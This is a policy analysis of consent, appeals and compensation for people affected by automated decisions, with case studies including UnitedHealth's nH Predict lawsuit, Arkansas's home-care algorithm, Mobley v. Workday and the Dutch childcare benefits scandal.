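One reply is that consent protects dignity even when it is imperfect. A therapist who asks before recording gives the patient a chance to object and treats her as someone with a say over what happens in the room. People also consent to surgery without foreseeing every complication. On this view, they need to know only roughly what could go wrong, so the second premise demands too much. The comparison with surgery has limits, though, because a surgeon has a professional duty to act in the patient's interest and a company that buys her data does not.

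A more practical reply is that an organisation can make consent valid by offering an equal alternative without AI. If the bank's employee decides within two days and offers the same interest rate, applicants don't need to bargain or foresee every inference the AI might make, because anyone who feels uneasy can choose the employee.

Offering an alternative to people who refuse answers the third premise well and the second partly. It doesn't answer the fourth, because the organisation can still use what it learned from those who accepted. The sceptics are therefore right about models that use some people's data to draw conclusions about everyone, and about decisions that people can't avoid. They are wrong about a tool like the AI note-taker, as long as the clinic doesn't use the recordings for anything else.

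### What can stand in for individual consent

Where nobody can realistically refuse, legislation has to set the limits that individuals would otherwise set for themselves. For facial recognition, a statute could fix who may be on a watchlist, how soon the police must delete everyone else's data and how often they may scan the same street. Such a statute binds the police even when passers-by don't know about it. But a legislature can authorise systems that the people most affected would have refused, as the Dutch parliament did with SyRI.

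Workers can sometimes negotiate together. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which the staff elect, before it introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. The council can also call in an expert on AI, normally at the employer's expense, which largely solves the problem that individual workers don't understand the system.

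Kaiser's therapists have had to negotiate without such powers. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker on their union's bargaining committee, asked managers about privacy protections for the recordings. She told American Community Media, in its joint article with The Markup, that the answer was essentially "We are compliant. That's it." She also said that managers recommend the tool to therapists who are in trouble for late paperwork. Those therapists, who have to ask patients for free consent, may feel unable to refuse the tool themselves.

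Collective agreements have weaknesses too. A majority can accept monitoring that mostly harms a minority, such as night-shift workers. The Court of Justice of the European Union partly addressed this danger in *K GmbH* (2024), a German case about an employer that had moved staff data to new software. It held that an agreement with a works council must comply with the GDPR's basic rules and that courts may review it fully. Collective agreements are also weaker for people outside the workforce, because job applicants don't elect the council and benefit claimants usually have no comparable body.

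Authorities can consult such groups instead. Before announcing its facial recognition law, the British government held a ten-week public consultation, surveyed 3,920 adults and spoke separately to under-represented groups, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). This is more than most agencies do. But unlike with consent, the authority may ignore the answer, as Amsterdam did when its advisory body of welfare recipients opposed Smart Check. An authority could give a consultation more force by publishing the objections and its reply to each before it decides.

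The last substitute for consent is an opt-out, which lets people leave the automated process and have a human decide. Because the system applies to anyone who does nothing, an opt-out is a weaker protection than consent. How much weaker depends on how many people know about it and can use it.

### Do people use opt-outs, and is the alternative equal?

Few people opt out, but the number varies greatly with publicity and design. Delta Air Lines reported in 2018 that fewer than 2 per cent of passengers at its Atlanta terminal declined facial recognition. Travellers may have liked it, or they may not have known they could refuse. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2020 that signs about facial recognition at American airports were sometimes missing or incomplete. In England, patients can opt out of sharing their health records for research and planning, and for years only a small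 minority did. After a plan to collect records from family doctors reached the news, more than a million people opted out in June 2021 alone.

The position of a button can also affect whether people consent. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues tested different cookie banners on 40 people. Removing the "reject" button from the first page increased consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The participants presumably cared as much about privacy whichever banner they saw, so a low opt-out rate is poor evidence that people approve of a system.

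American companies often make opting out difficult even where the law requires a clear and simple procedure. A May 2026 study of 38 large companies by the research centre EPIC found that manipulative designs gave people only "the illusion of choice" (Gizmodo, *The Dark Patterns Keeping You From Opting Out of Data Sharing*). About a dozen made people log in or pay for a subscription before opting out (Bloomberg Law, *Uber, Meta Make it Hard for Users to Stop Data Sales*). Hospitals can make it even harder. At one, Rosenblat (2026) needed a notary to opt out of sharing her records.

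All of these opt-outs concern the use of data. There is much less evidence about people who ask for a human decision, and hardly any about whether they do as well as those who accept the software. New York's hiring law might have provided some, but *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 13 had posted the notice the law requires. Some of the others may have had no duty to post one, because the law lets employers judge for themselves whether it covers their tools. Either way, few candidates can have learned that they could ask for an alternative.

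A benefits agency that lets people choose a caseworker instead of software could test whether the two routes are equally generous. Suppose that 10,000 people claim, 500 of them ask for a caseworker, and 70 per cent of those receive the benefit, against 80 per cent of the rest. People with complicated claims may be more likely to want a human, so the gap does not prove that caseworkers are harsher. The agency should therefore also send 500 randomly chosen claims from the software group to the same caseworkers. If they approve about 80 per cent of these, the two routes are probably similarly generous.

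An agency that lets claimants choose a caseworker instead of software would also have to compare the waiting times. If claimants are paid within two days when they accept the software but wait 30 days for a caseworker, someone with rent due cannot realistically refuse the software, however fair the caseworkers are. Paying everyone provisionally from the second day would remove most of that difference.

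## Challenging an individual decision

Most people cannot choose whether software or a caseworker decides their case, so their protection depends on whether they can dispute the result. Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed. A right of appeal does not make a decision contestable if nobody can use it in time.

### What a working challenge needs

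Suppose an agency stops a woman's rent benefit because her employer's late payroll report put two months' wages into one. To get the benefit back, she has to complete five steps:

1. She learns that the agency has made a decision. A benefit claimant usually notices when the money stops, but a job applicant whom software ranked 800th may never hear anything.
2. She gets reasons that are specific enough to check. "Your income is too high" does not reveal the duplicated wage, but the monthly figures do.
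3. She reaches somebody with the power to change the decision, which a helpline worker who can only read from a screen does not have.
4. She keeps the benefit in the meantime.
5. She gets an answer before the harm becomes permanent, which for her means before the landlord evicts her.

People drop out at every step. If 60 per cent complete each one, only about 8 per cent reach the end.

Someone who has lost the benefits that paid her rent has little time to collect payslips as evidence, while the agency saves money for as long as the dispute lasts. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their benefits. US states must also generally continue Medicaid benefits during an appeal if the recipient asks in time, but they may reclaim the cost if she loses. That risk can deter even people with good cases.

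Lack of access to evidence may slow a challenge as well as weaken it. In Stewart's collection of 168 disputes, 17 of the 28 in which people had no access to evidence were still ongoing, compared with 31 of the other 140.

### Choosing a route

A British benefit claimant has five main routes, which differ in what they cost and what they can change.

| Route | Cost to the claimant | Typical duration | Available outcome |
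| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal review by the agency | Free | Weeks to months | A new decision |
| Ombudsman | Free | Months, normally after the agency's own complaints procedure | A recommendation, such as an apology or payment, which the agency can usually refuse |
| Data protection authority | Free | News of progress or an outcome within three months, but investigations can take years | Orders to correct data or stop using it, and fines, but no ruling on the benefit itself |
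| Tribunal | Free for benefit appeals | Often more than six months | A new decision that binds the agency |
| Court, by judicial review | About £1,000 in court fees, plus lawyers and possibly the other side's costs | Months to years | Cancellation of the decision, after which the agency usually decides again |

When a wage has been recorded twice, internal review is the obvious first step because a caseworker can correct the error in minutes. But the reviewer works for the agency that made the mistake and may look at the same wrong record. Roughly six in ten British claimants who get a tribunal hearing about a benefit win their case, usually after the agency has already reviewed the decision. People who persist that far probably have better cases than average, but the agency's reviews evidently miss many errors.

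A data protection authority is more useful for obtaining or correcting data than for restoring income. The Dutch regulator fined Uber six years after the drivers' organisation complained, and the drivers receive none of the money. A court is poorly suited to a dispute over one month's rent, but it may be the only body that can strike down a rule that has led to thousands of refusals.

Some people have no suitable route. In the UK, the Joint Committee on Human Rights warned, gaps between regulators can leave them without redress.

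### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

An appeals process can help most of the people who use it and still leave most mistakes uncorrected. The American health insurer UnitedHealth faces roughly this accusation in a lawsuit over Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal health programme for older people, and a tool called nH Predict.

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses the tool for patients who go from hospital to a nursing facility to recover. It compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of six million others, and estimates how long the patient will need to stay.

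Patients and bereaved families sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company stops paying when the time estimated by the tool runs out, whatever the patient's doctors advise, and disciplines staff who depart from the estimate. Gene Lokken, aged 91, had broken his leg and ankle. The company paid for 20 days of his care in July 2022 and then stopped. His family appealed without success and, according to the complaint, paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

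Glennette Kell's experience, as the complaint describes it, shows why winning an appeal may not be enough. She needed about three months of nursing care after emergency surgery on her leg, but after two weeks UnitedHealth told her it would stop paying. She appealed to an outside reviewer, which restored her cover on 27 September 2023, but the company had sent her a second denial the day before. She appealed again, lost, and paid about $10,000 herself. After another operation in November, she went home without nursing care because she expected more denials.

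The complaint alleges that more than 90 per cent of appealed denials are reversed, but that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. Neither figure is reliable. The plaintiffs allege the 90 per cent figure "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but have not yet proved it. The 0.2 per cent figure comes from research on a different kind of insurance, the plans that Americans buy on the marketplaces created by the Affordable Care Act.

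Better figures exist for Medicare Advantage as a whole. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, reports that in 2023 insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment. Patients appealed about 12 per cent of these denials and won more than 80 per cent of the appeals. This means that at least 307,000 denials were overturned and about 2.8 million were never challenged. Potter is a prominent critic of the industry, and the figures cover all insurers and all kinds of treatment, but they show a similar, less extreme pattern.

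The complaint also calls the 90 per cent figure the tool's error rate, which doesn't follow even if the figure is right. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so denials that nobody appealed may have been correct more often. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth usually gives in when a case reaches a judge, but an insurer may do that because fighting costs more than paying. Several of the named plaintiffs lost their appeals to the outside reviewers. According to the industry figures, appeals overturned about 10 per cent of all denials, but nobody knows how many of the rest were wrong.

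UnitedHealth Group rejects the accusation in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It says that only doctors deny cover, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Some 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not refuse it, and refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors. The coordinators use the tool to plan a patient's discharge and to help set when they check whether the patient still needs care. Even on this account, the tool influences when a patient's cover is reviewed, although not what the doctor then decides.

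UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, also denies the alleged reversal rate and the alleged practice of sending a new denial after each successful appeal. It accepts that the Medicare appeals process has five stages, from the insurer to a national appeals council, and that outside reviewers can restore benefits only case by case.

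No court has yet decided which side is right. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It let two contract claims continue, which depend on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. None of the plaintiffs had completed all five stages of appeal, as the law normally requires before a lawsuit. Snowbeck's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that Judge John Tunheim waived this requirement because the plaintiffs had suffered irreparable injury and "the exhaustion would be futile". He ruled before the evidence had been tested.

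On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents about its use of AI in claims, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The plaintiffs have until 31 December to ask the court to let them represent other patients. Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the case is due to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after it began.

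*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) explains that, under one theory of loss, the plaintiffs want to recover the extra premium that members paid for a kind of review they allegedly did not get. This theory lets the plaintiffs avoid arguing over each patient's medical needs.

### What appeals can correct

In the benefits example, weak review by caseworkers left 3,465 innocent people flagged. Suppose the agency decides against all of them, 2 per cent appeal, and 90 per cent of those win. About 69 people appeal and 62 get the right decision. The agency can report that nine in ten appeals succeed, but 3,403 of the 3,465 people, or 98 per cent, are still wrongly refused.

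The number of corrected decisions is the number of wrong ones multiplied by the appeal rate and the success rate. Raising the success rate to 100 per cent would help only seven more people. If 20 per cent appealed instead of 2 per cent, about 624 people would win. An agency should therefore try to get more people to appeal, for example by including a one-page form in the refusal letter, before it improves the hearings.

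The agency could correct more errors by checking similar files after each successful appeal. Suppose that 1,700 of the 3,465 errors come from late payroll reports, and that about 31 of the people affected by these will win on appeal. After the first win, the agency can search its records for everyone with two wage payments in one month. If it finds and corrects 80 per cent of the remaining payroll errors, it corrects about 1,335 more decisions, bringing the total to almost 1,400. The share of wrong decisions corrected rises from 2 to 40 per cent with no additional appeals.

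| Arrangement | Wrong decisions corrected | Share of 3,465 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% appeal, 90% win | 62 | 2% |
| 2% appeal, all win | 69 | 2% |
| 20% appeal, 90% win | 624 | 18% |
| 2% appeal, 90% win, and the agency rechecks similar files | About 1,400 | 40% |

Rechecking works only if the agency records why each appeal succeeded and the cause leaves a trace it can search for, which a caseworker's misreading of a handwritten letter does not. Rechecking can also miss rare faults. If a fault harms only 50 people, there is about a 40 per cent chance that none of them will appeal successfully, so the agency still needs to check a random sample of refusals.

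Agencies have an incentive not to look for more mistakes. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, tribunal members ruled that income averaging could not prove a debt, yet the department kept using it in other people's cases.

### Arkansas and the study of 43 disputes

When individual appeals leave the system unchanged, people may have to challenge the system itself. In 2016, Arkansas replaced nurses' judgement about how many hours of home care a disabled or elderly person needed with an algorithm. An assessor asked a long list of questions, and the software used the answers to place the person in a group with a fixed number of hours.

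*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and had 56 hours of help a week. A new system cut this to 32, and the nurse who assessed her could not explain why. Dobbs could challenge an answer on the assessment form, but if every answer was right, the cut followed automatically. Litigation revealed that the software did not properly account for diabetes or cerebral palsy, errors that had affected hundreds of people. Someone looking only at their own form could not have discovered this.

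Arkansas is one of the cases that Pi and colleagues used to study how such disputes develop. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "lawsuit" and "petition", and added cases from news reports and two earlier academic studies. After removing duplicates, they had 87 candidates. They kept disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases when further ones revealed no new patterns, which left 43.

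One researcher classified every case and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the first researcher had missed a source. The study identifies six ways organisations respond, and Arkansas used at least four of them.

| Response | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions |
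| Denying or playing down harm | Arkansas officials stressed that some people had gained hours, although nearly half had lost a substantial number |
| Restricting challenges | Arkansas argued that people had to finish the department's own appeals before going to court |
| Defending the algorithm | Arkansas called its system "much more objective" than human assessors |
| Avoiding scrutiny | UnitedHealth argued that the plaintiffs did not need broad access to the details of its algorithm |
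| Making small concessions or delaying | Arkansas adjusted individual cases but resisted an audit of the whole system |

Some of these responses can be legitimate, because human assessors do differ and requiring people to appeal before they sue keeps simple mistakes out of court. In Arkansas, however, the department's own appeals could not fix a faulty formula, and the state's Supreme Court rejected the argument that people had to use them before suing.

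Pi and colleagues also found five factors that shaped the outcomes:

- whether the harm is concrete and somebody can trace it to a particular organisation
- whether the people affected have allies and publicity
- what change would cost the organisation, and whether it has an alternative
- whether anyone can enforce a ruling
- how the challengers define the problem

Most of these favoured the Arkansas recipients. Losing 24 hours of help a week is a concrete harm, and one department had caused it. Legal Aid of Arkansas represented several recipients. The state had also managed without the algorithm before. The lawyers argued, without relying on the mathematics, that the department had not properly notified the public before adopting the new method. A state judge struck the method down on that ground in 2018. The department made back payments and eventually abandoned the algorithm, but in 2019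 it introduced another assessment tool.

According to the study, strength in one factor does not make up for weakness in another. Clearview AI has largely avoided paying fines from several European regulators because it has no office or assets in Europe. British students got rid of an algorithm for school grades within weeks in 2020 because the harm was obvious and the government could use teachers' grades instead. Tracing the harm matters most at the start of a challenge, and enforcement matters most after a win. Idaho, for example, agreed in 2017 to replace its tool for disability budgets and still hasn't.

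The cases show what kinds of response exist, but not how common each is. Pi and colleagues relied on public sources, so their sample leaves out claimants who gave up after one letter and agencies that apologised and fixed the mistake the next day, since neither makes the news. Organisations may therefore be more cooperative than the study suggests, or people may give up much earlier. The sample also includes protests over data centres and military contracts, which have little in common with an appeal over a rent benefit.

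### Knowing whom to challenge: Mobley v. Workday

Arkansas residents at least knew which department had cut their hours. Job applicants often face two organisations, each of which can say the other is responsible. The employer may not understand the software that screened the applicants, and the company that built it may say that it didn't hire or reject anybody.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through recruitment software from the American company Workday and received no offers. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

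Workday argued that employment discrimination law did not apply to it because it only supplied software and its customers made the hiring decisions. The argument has some force, because an employer can choose how to configure a tool and which recommendations to follow. But if the court had accepted it fully, Mobley would have needed to sue more than 100 employers, none of which could see the pattern across the others.

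In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated to it the traditional task of screening and rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, which applicants aged 40 and over can join. The group could be very large, since Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period concerned.

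Neither ruling establishes that the software discriminated. Pi and colleagues still listed the case as unresolved in June 2026. They said this was partly because responsibility is spread among Workday and its many customers.

An applicant should be able to complain without working out how the employer and the AI provider divided the task. The employer made or approved the decision, so it should have to accept the challenge, obtain whatever it needs from the provider and send one answer. If the same fault affects applicants to many employers, those applicants also need a claim against the provider, because no single employer can correct the fault.

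### Rights to appeal in the EU, the UK and American states

The law in most places gives stronger rights to learn about an automated decision than to have it changed. The main general rights to a review are these:

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can demand | In force in early December 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, Article 22 of the GDPR | Solely automated decisions with serious effects | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision, if it rests on contract or consent | Yes |
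| EU, Platform Work Directive | Decisions about platform workers that software takes or supports | An explanation, and a written reply to a request for review within two weeks | National laws were due by 2 December 2026 |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Solely automated decisions with serious effects | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | Yes |
| Minnesota, consumer privacy law | Profiling behind decisions in fields such as lending and housing | The reasons, and a new evaluation if the data were wrong | Yes |
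| Colorado, 2026 law | Important decisions that software materially influences | Correction of wrong data, and human review as far as is commercially reasonable | No, from 1 January 2027 |
| California, privacy regulations | Important decisions in which software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement | A way to opt out, unless the company offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision | No, from 1 January 2027 |

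Colorado narrowed such rights before they took effect. Its 2024 AI Act would have let people appeal against harmful decisions, with human review where technically feasible. The state postponed the Act until June 2026, then replaced it in May. The new law drops most of the duties to assess systems in advance. It still covers software that only influences a decision, so it is broader on this point than the British and general EU rules. But a company that rejects 50,000 applicants could avoid reviewing their complaints by arguing that doing so is not commercially reasonable, even though a company of that size may have made the most mistakes. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so an applicant the company ignores can't sue under it.

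The EU AI Act does not itself give anyone a right to have a decision changed. Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority, the body that checks whether AI products follow the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but it does not have to rule on the case or meet a deadline. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority must investigate a complaint to an appropriate extent, and complainants can go to court if they hear nothing for three months. Article 85 has applied since August 2026, but a complaint about a benefits or hiring system can rarely rely on the Act's duties for high-risk systems before they start in December 2027. Article 85 may be most useful to trade unions and campaigners who have collected similar complaints and want an authority to examine the system.

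The Platform Work Directive goes furthest, although it protects only people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. A human must take any decision to suspend a worker or close an account, and the platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If a decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to avoid similar decisions in future, if necessary by changing the software or no longer using it. But it does not have to reopen similar decisions it has already made, so a driver suspended last month because of the same fault still has to appeal.

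## Compensation and correction after large-scale harm

A driver can appeal against one wrongful suspension, but when the same fault has harmed 40,000 people, separate appeals would take decades and miss everyone who never complained. The organisation responsible has to look for the people it harmed, decide what it owes them and stop the fault from recurring. The Netherlands has been trying to do this since 2020 for parents whom its tax authority wrongly treated as fraudsters, and Australia has done it for the victims of Robodebt.

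### Six forms of redress

Redress means everything that puts a wrong right. Suppose an agency stops a woman's rent benefit by mistake and her landlord evicts her before anyone notices.

| Form of redress | What it does for her | What it leaves undone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversal | The agency cancels the decision and her benefit resumes | She still owes rent for the missing months |
| Repayment | The agency pays her those months, or returns money it wrongly collected | She has still lost her home |
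| Compensation | She gets money for the consequences, such as moving costs and distress | She usually has to show what the mistake caused |
| Apology | The agency acknowledges that she did nothing wrong | She is no better off financially |
| Sanction | A regulator fines the agency, or an official loses a job | She receives none of the money |
| Change of practice | The agency corrects the fault, so that others keep their homes | It comes too late for her |

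Reversing decisions and repaying money are the easiest remedies to arrange because the agency can work out both from its own records. Compensation depends on events outside those records, such as an eviction or an illness, and on whether the mistake caused them.

An apology costs the state little money but can matter a great deal to people it has accused of fraud, because repaying them does not withdraw the accusation. The Rechtbank Midden-Nederland (2025), a Dutch district court, found that the parents in the benefits scandal had suffered damage to their sense of justice as well as their finances because officials had labelled them fraudsters.

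### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The benefits office of the Dutch tax authority pays working parents a childcare benefit in advance and checks their claims later, so parents who received too much have to pay some of it back. From 2013 the office used a risk classification model to score applications, and staff examined those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model's indicators included whether the applicant was Dutch, and staff could not see why a score was high. Parents did not have to be Dutch to qualify. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

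The model only selected applications for examination, and the office also found suspects without it, for example by investigating all the customers of a childminding agency. The repayments did the worst damage. Suppose a mother's childcare cost €12,000 a year, with the benefit covering €10,000 and the mother owing €2,000. If she could prove payment of only €1,500, the office could reclaim all €10,000. A rule that reduced the benefit in proportion to the missing €500 would have cost her about €420.

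Until October 2019, the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law, so appeals rarely helped. The office also refused instalment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence, and it recovered debts by withholding their other benefits. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) lists serious financial trouble, divorces and the removal of children from their parents among the consequences.

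In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax authority and ministers, but also parliament, which had passed the strict law, and the administrative courts, which had upheld it. The cabinet resigned the next month. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind to People and the Law* (2024), looked at fraud policy more broadly and warned that a similar scandal could happen again.

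### The recovery operation step by step

Just before Christmas 2020 the cabinet promised every victim at least €30,000. It expected several thousand victims, but almost 70,000 parents applied. The operation has four steps:

1. A quick first test decides whether a parent is a victim. Those who pass receive €30,000, whatever they lost.
2. A full assessment goes through the file year by year and includes a conversation with the parent. If it arrives at more than €30,000, the state pays the difference.
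3. The state cancels debts to public bodies and pays off many private ones. It also pays victims' children up to €10,000 each.
4. Parents whose losses were higher still can claim additional damages, for example for a lost home or business.

By the end of 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the government's answers to questions from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. After the full assessment, compensation stayed at €30,000 for about 60 per cent of victims. The average was about €40,400, so the other 40 per cent must have received around €56,000 on average. The full assessment also recognised 14,805 parents who had failed the first test, about a third of all victims.

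The operation had cost about €6.9 billion by then. Only about €1.7 billion went on the €30,000 payments and the top-ups from the full assessment. The rest covered items such as debts, additional damages, practical support and administration. The organisation that runs the recovery had 420 full-time posts in January 2021 and 2,320 four years later.

Parents gave the full assessment an average mark of 7.1 out of 10, but 41 per cent of those surveyed gave the procedure for objecting to its result a failing mark.

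### Additional damages and the delays

The fourth step has caused the longest waits. At first, parents had to take their claims to a Committee for Actual Damages, which examined each loss individually. The government estimated that the committee would need another 10 to 20 years to work through the queue, and in February 2026 the committee stopped taking new cases. Parents now have three main routes.

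| Route | Basis for the amount | What the parent has to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien | A fixed sum for each type of event, such as losing a job | That the events plausibly happened |
| MijnHerstel, a government website | The same fixed sums | The same |
| Individual calculation, open since late September 2026 | The actual loss | The size of the loss, and that the benefit problems caused it |

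The fixed sums spare parents from proving the cause of each loss. Under the *Handleiding MijnHerstel* (2025), the guide to the website, officials may assume an event is linked to the benefit problems if it probably happened, fits the parent's story and matches the dates of the tax authority's actions. A mother who says she lost her job a year after the first demand does not need a document that connects the two. However, parents who repaid less than €2,000 a year over one or two years must explain why such sums did so much damage, unless, for example, they were living at or below the subsistence level.

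The *Handleiding voor ouders*, the guide to the individual calculation, asks parents to show the cause of all their losses with documents and a personal explanation. The calculation is meant for people with unusually large losses. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a finance ministry letter to parliament of 17 March, warns that parents who reject a fixed offer for an exact calculation cannot go back to the offer and may end up with less.

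Parents who settled for fixed sums through SGH have received more than €76,000 on average, compared with about €26,000 from the old committee. The two groups differ, so their losses may too, but the government also attributes the gap to differences in how SGH and the committee judged the cause of losses.

Processing claims is slow even with fixed sums. Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported in September that SGH was completing about 300 claims a month and would need to complete at least 675 a month to meet the government's end-of-2027 target. At 300 a month, it would complete about 4,500 more claims by then, compared with about 10,000 at 675 a month.

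Courts have not been able to speed up decisions. By the end of 2025 they had ordered the benefits office 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and the office had missed the date 14,083 times. Dutch courts normally back such orders with a daily penalty paid to the person waiting. In June 2026 the Council of State suspended these penalties until June 2027 for late decisions on additional damages. It confirmed the suspension in two rulings of 2 December, summarised in *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen op aanvragen* (Raad van State, 2026). About 16,000 parents were still waiting. The judges could not work out a realistic deadline, so they kept the statutory two weeks, which they admitted was unrealistic. They also found that penalties were now counterproductive, which leaves parents with no way to enforce the two-week deadline.

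### Did the state compensate 20,000 people by mistake?

On 15 June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the roughly 44,000 people who received compensation had not been victims. It based this on seven closely involved sources and on internal emails and memos. At €30,000 each, the payments to these parents would total at least €600 million.

The dispute is about letters in which the benefits office asked parents for evidence. The office had stopped many parents' payments because they did not reply. During the recovery operation, if a parent said no letter had come and officials could not find a copy, the officials believed the parent and treated the stopped payments as a sign of bias. They could find hardly any copies from before 2017. But the office had also kept a register of letters sent and replies received. The government's audit service examined this register, and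 its report went to parliament in February 2026. NL Times writes that the auditors had no doubt about the register's accuracy. It also writes that NRC's sources accuse senior officials and politicians of ignoring warnings for years because they feared being accused of treating parents unfairly again.

In a second letter, dated 3 July, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) rejects NRC's account as incorrect and incomplete. According to the ministry, the register can prove that the office sent a standard letter but not how the parent responded. For instance, some parents handed in documents at a counter, and staff did not always process them properly. The ministry had also said in March that once officials had recognised a parent as a victim because of a missing letter, they did not look for other reasons. A parent with a letter on the register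 might still have been a victim because the office had reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a small shortfall.

These are good reasons to doubt the exact figure, but they do not show that the true number is small. About 34,000 parents were recognised for at least one year on the basis of institutional bias, according to *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Eerenberg (Financiën)* (Eerenberg, 2026), a junior finance minister's reply to questions from parliament. The government does not know how many of these cases depended on missing letters.

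One court has considered the register as evidence. A family had received €718,250, including €430,250 for the mother and about €260,000 for the father, and the children sued for more. The register listed several requests and reminders to the mother. On 24 June 2026 the district court held that the tax authority had not acted unlawfully towards her. Eerenberg replied that a civil court does not decide who counts as a victim under the scheme, and that the family could still appeal. By the end of June the state had relied on the register in eight civil cases, and in all eight it had found letters it had earlier assumed were missing. Because the state has little reason to cite the register when it contains no letters, these cases do not give an error rate for the whole scheme.

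The ministry says it could establish the number of mistaken payments only by reassessing every parent, which it refuses to do because this would be unworkable and cause great distress. But fully reassessing 400 randomly chosen files would be enough to estimate the share of mistaken payments to within about five percentage points, and the state could promise those 400 families in advance that they would keep their money.

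The government has already promised not to reclaim compensation, except from people who deliberately gave false information or knew they had no right to it. This is the right decision even if NRC's figure is correct. Parents have relied on official letters that call them victims, and sudden demands for repayment caused the original harm. Since February, officials have checked the register in new assessments and objections.

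### The state's liability to children

The repayments also affected children. Their flat payment of up to €10,000 depends on their age, not on what happened to them, and some have gone to court for more.

On 25 November 2026 the District Court of The Hague held the state liable to one mother's children. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that the benefits office had reclaimed large sums from her over eight years and deducted them from other benefits, so her debts kept growing. The state argued that it had wronged only the mother and that the children had already received their flat payment.

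The court agreed that the benefit rules protected the mother, as the applicant, and did not protect her children against this kind of harm. But under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, authorities must take children's interests into account in every decision that affects them. The state could have foreseen that repayments on this scale would push the family into serious hardship, and it had not considered the children enough. It therefore breached an unwritten duty of care towards them.

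The judges stressed that the case was exceptional and that their ruling does not make the state liable to every victim's child. They have not set an amount, and they urged both sides to settle. The crucial difference between the two court cases is that in The Hague the state had admitted its liability to the mother, whereas in June the court found that the state had not acted unlawfully. On 3 December three members of parliament, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, put questions to the government about the ruling.

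Parents can sue instead of using the scheme. According to Engwirda (2025), some did so in 2023 and won in two district courts on consecutive days. But as the government told the Tweede Kamer that year, a civil court expects the parent to prove the damage and its cause. This route therefore suits people with good records and a lawyer.

### Fast flat payments or slow exact ones

The designers of every large compensation scheme have to choose between paying everyone the same amount quickly and working out what each person lost. Suppose that of 1,000 victims, 600 lost €10,000 each, 300 lost €40,000 each and 100 lost €150,000 each, a total of €33 million. A flat payment of €30,000 would cost slightly less, €30 million, and the state could send it within months. But it would give 600 people three times what they lost and leave 100 people €120,000 short each.

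Flat payments are vulnerable to mistakes about who is a victim. If the state uses a short test to decide who gets paid, and 1,000 victims and 1,000 people who lost nothing pass it, the cost doubles. An exact assessment of each person's losses would expose most of these claims, because people who lost nothing have no losses to document. It would also turn away some real victims, especially those who lost their papers along with their homes.

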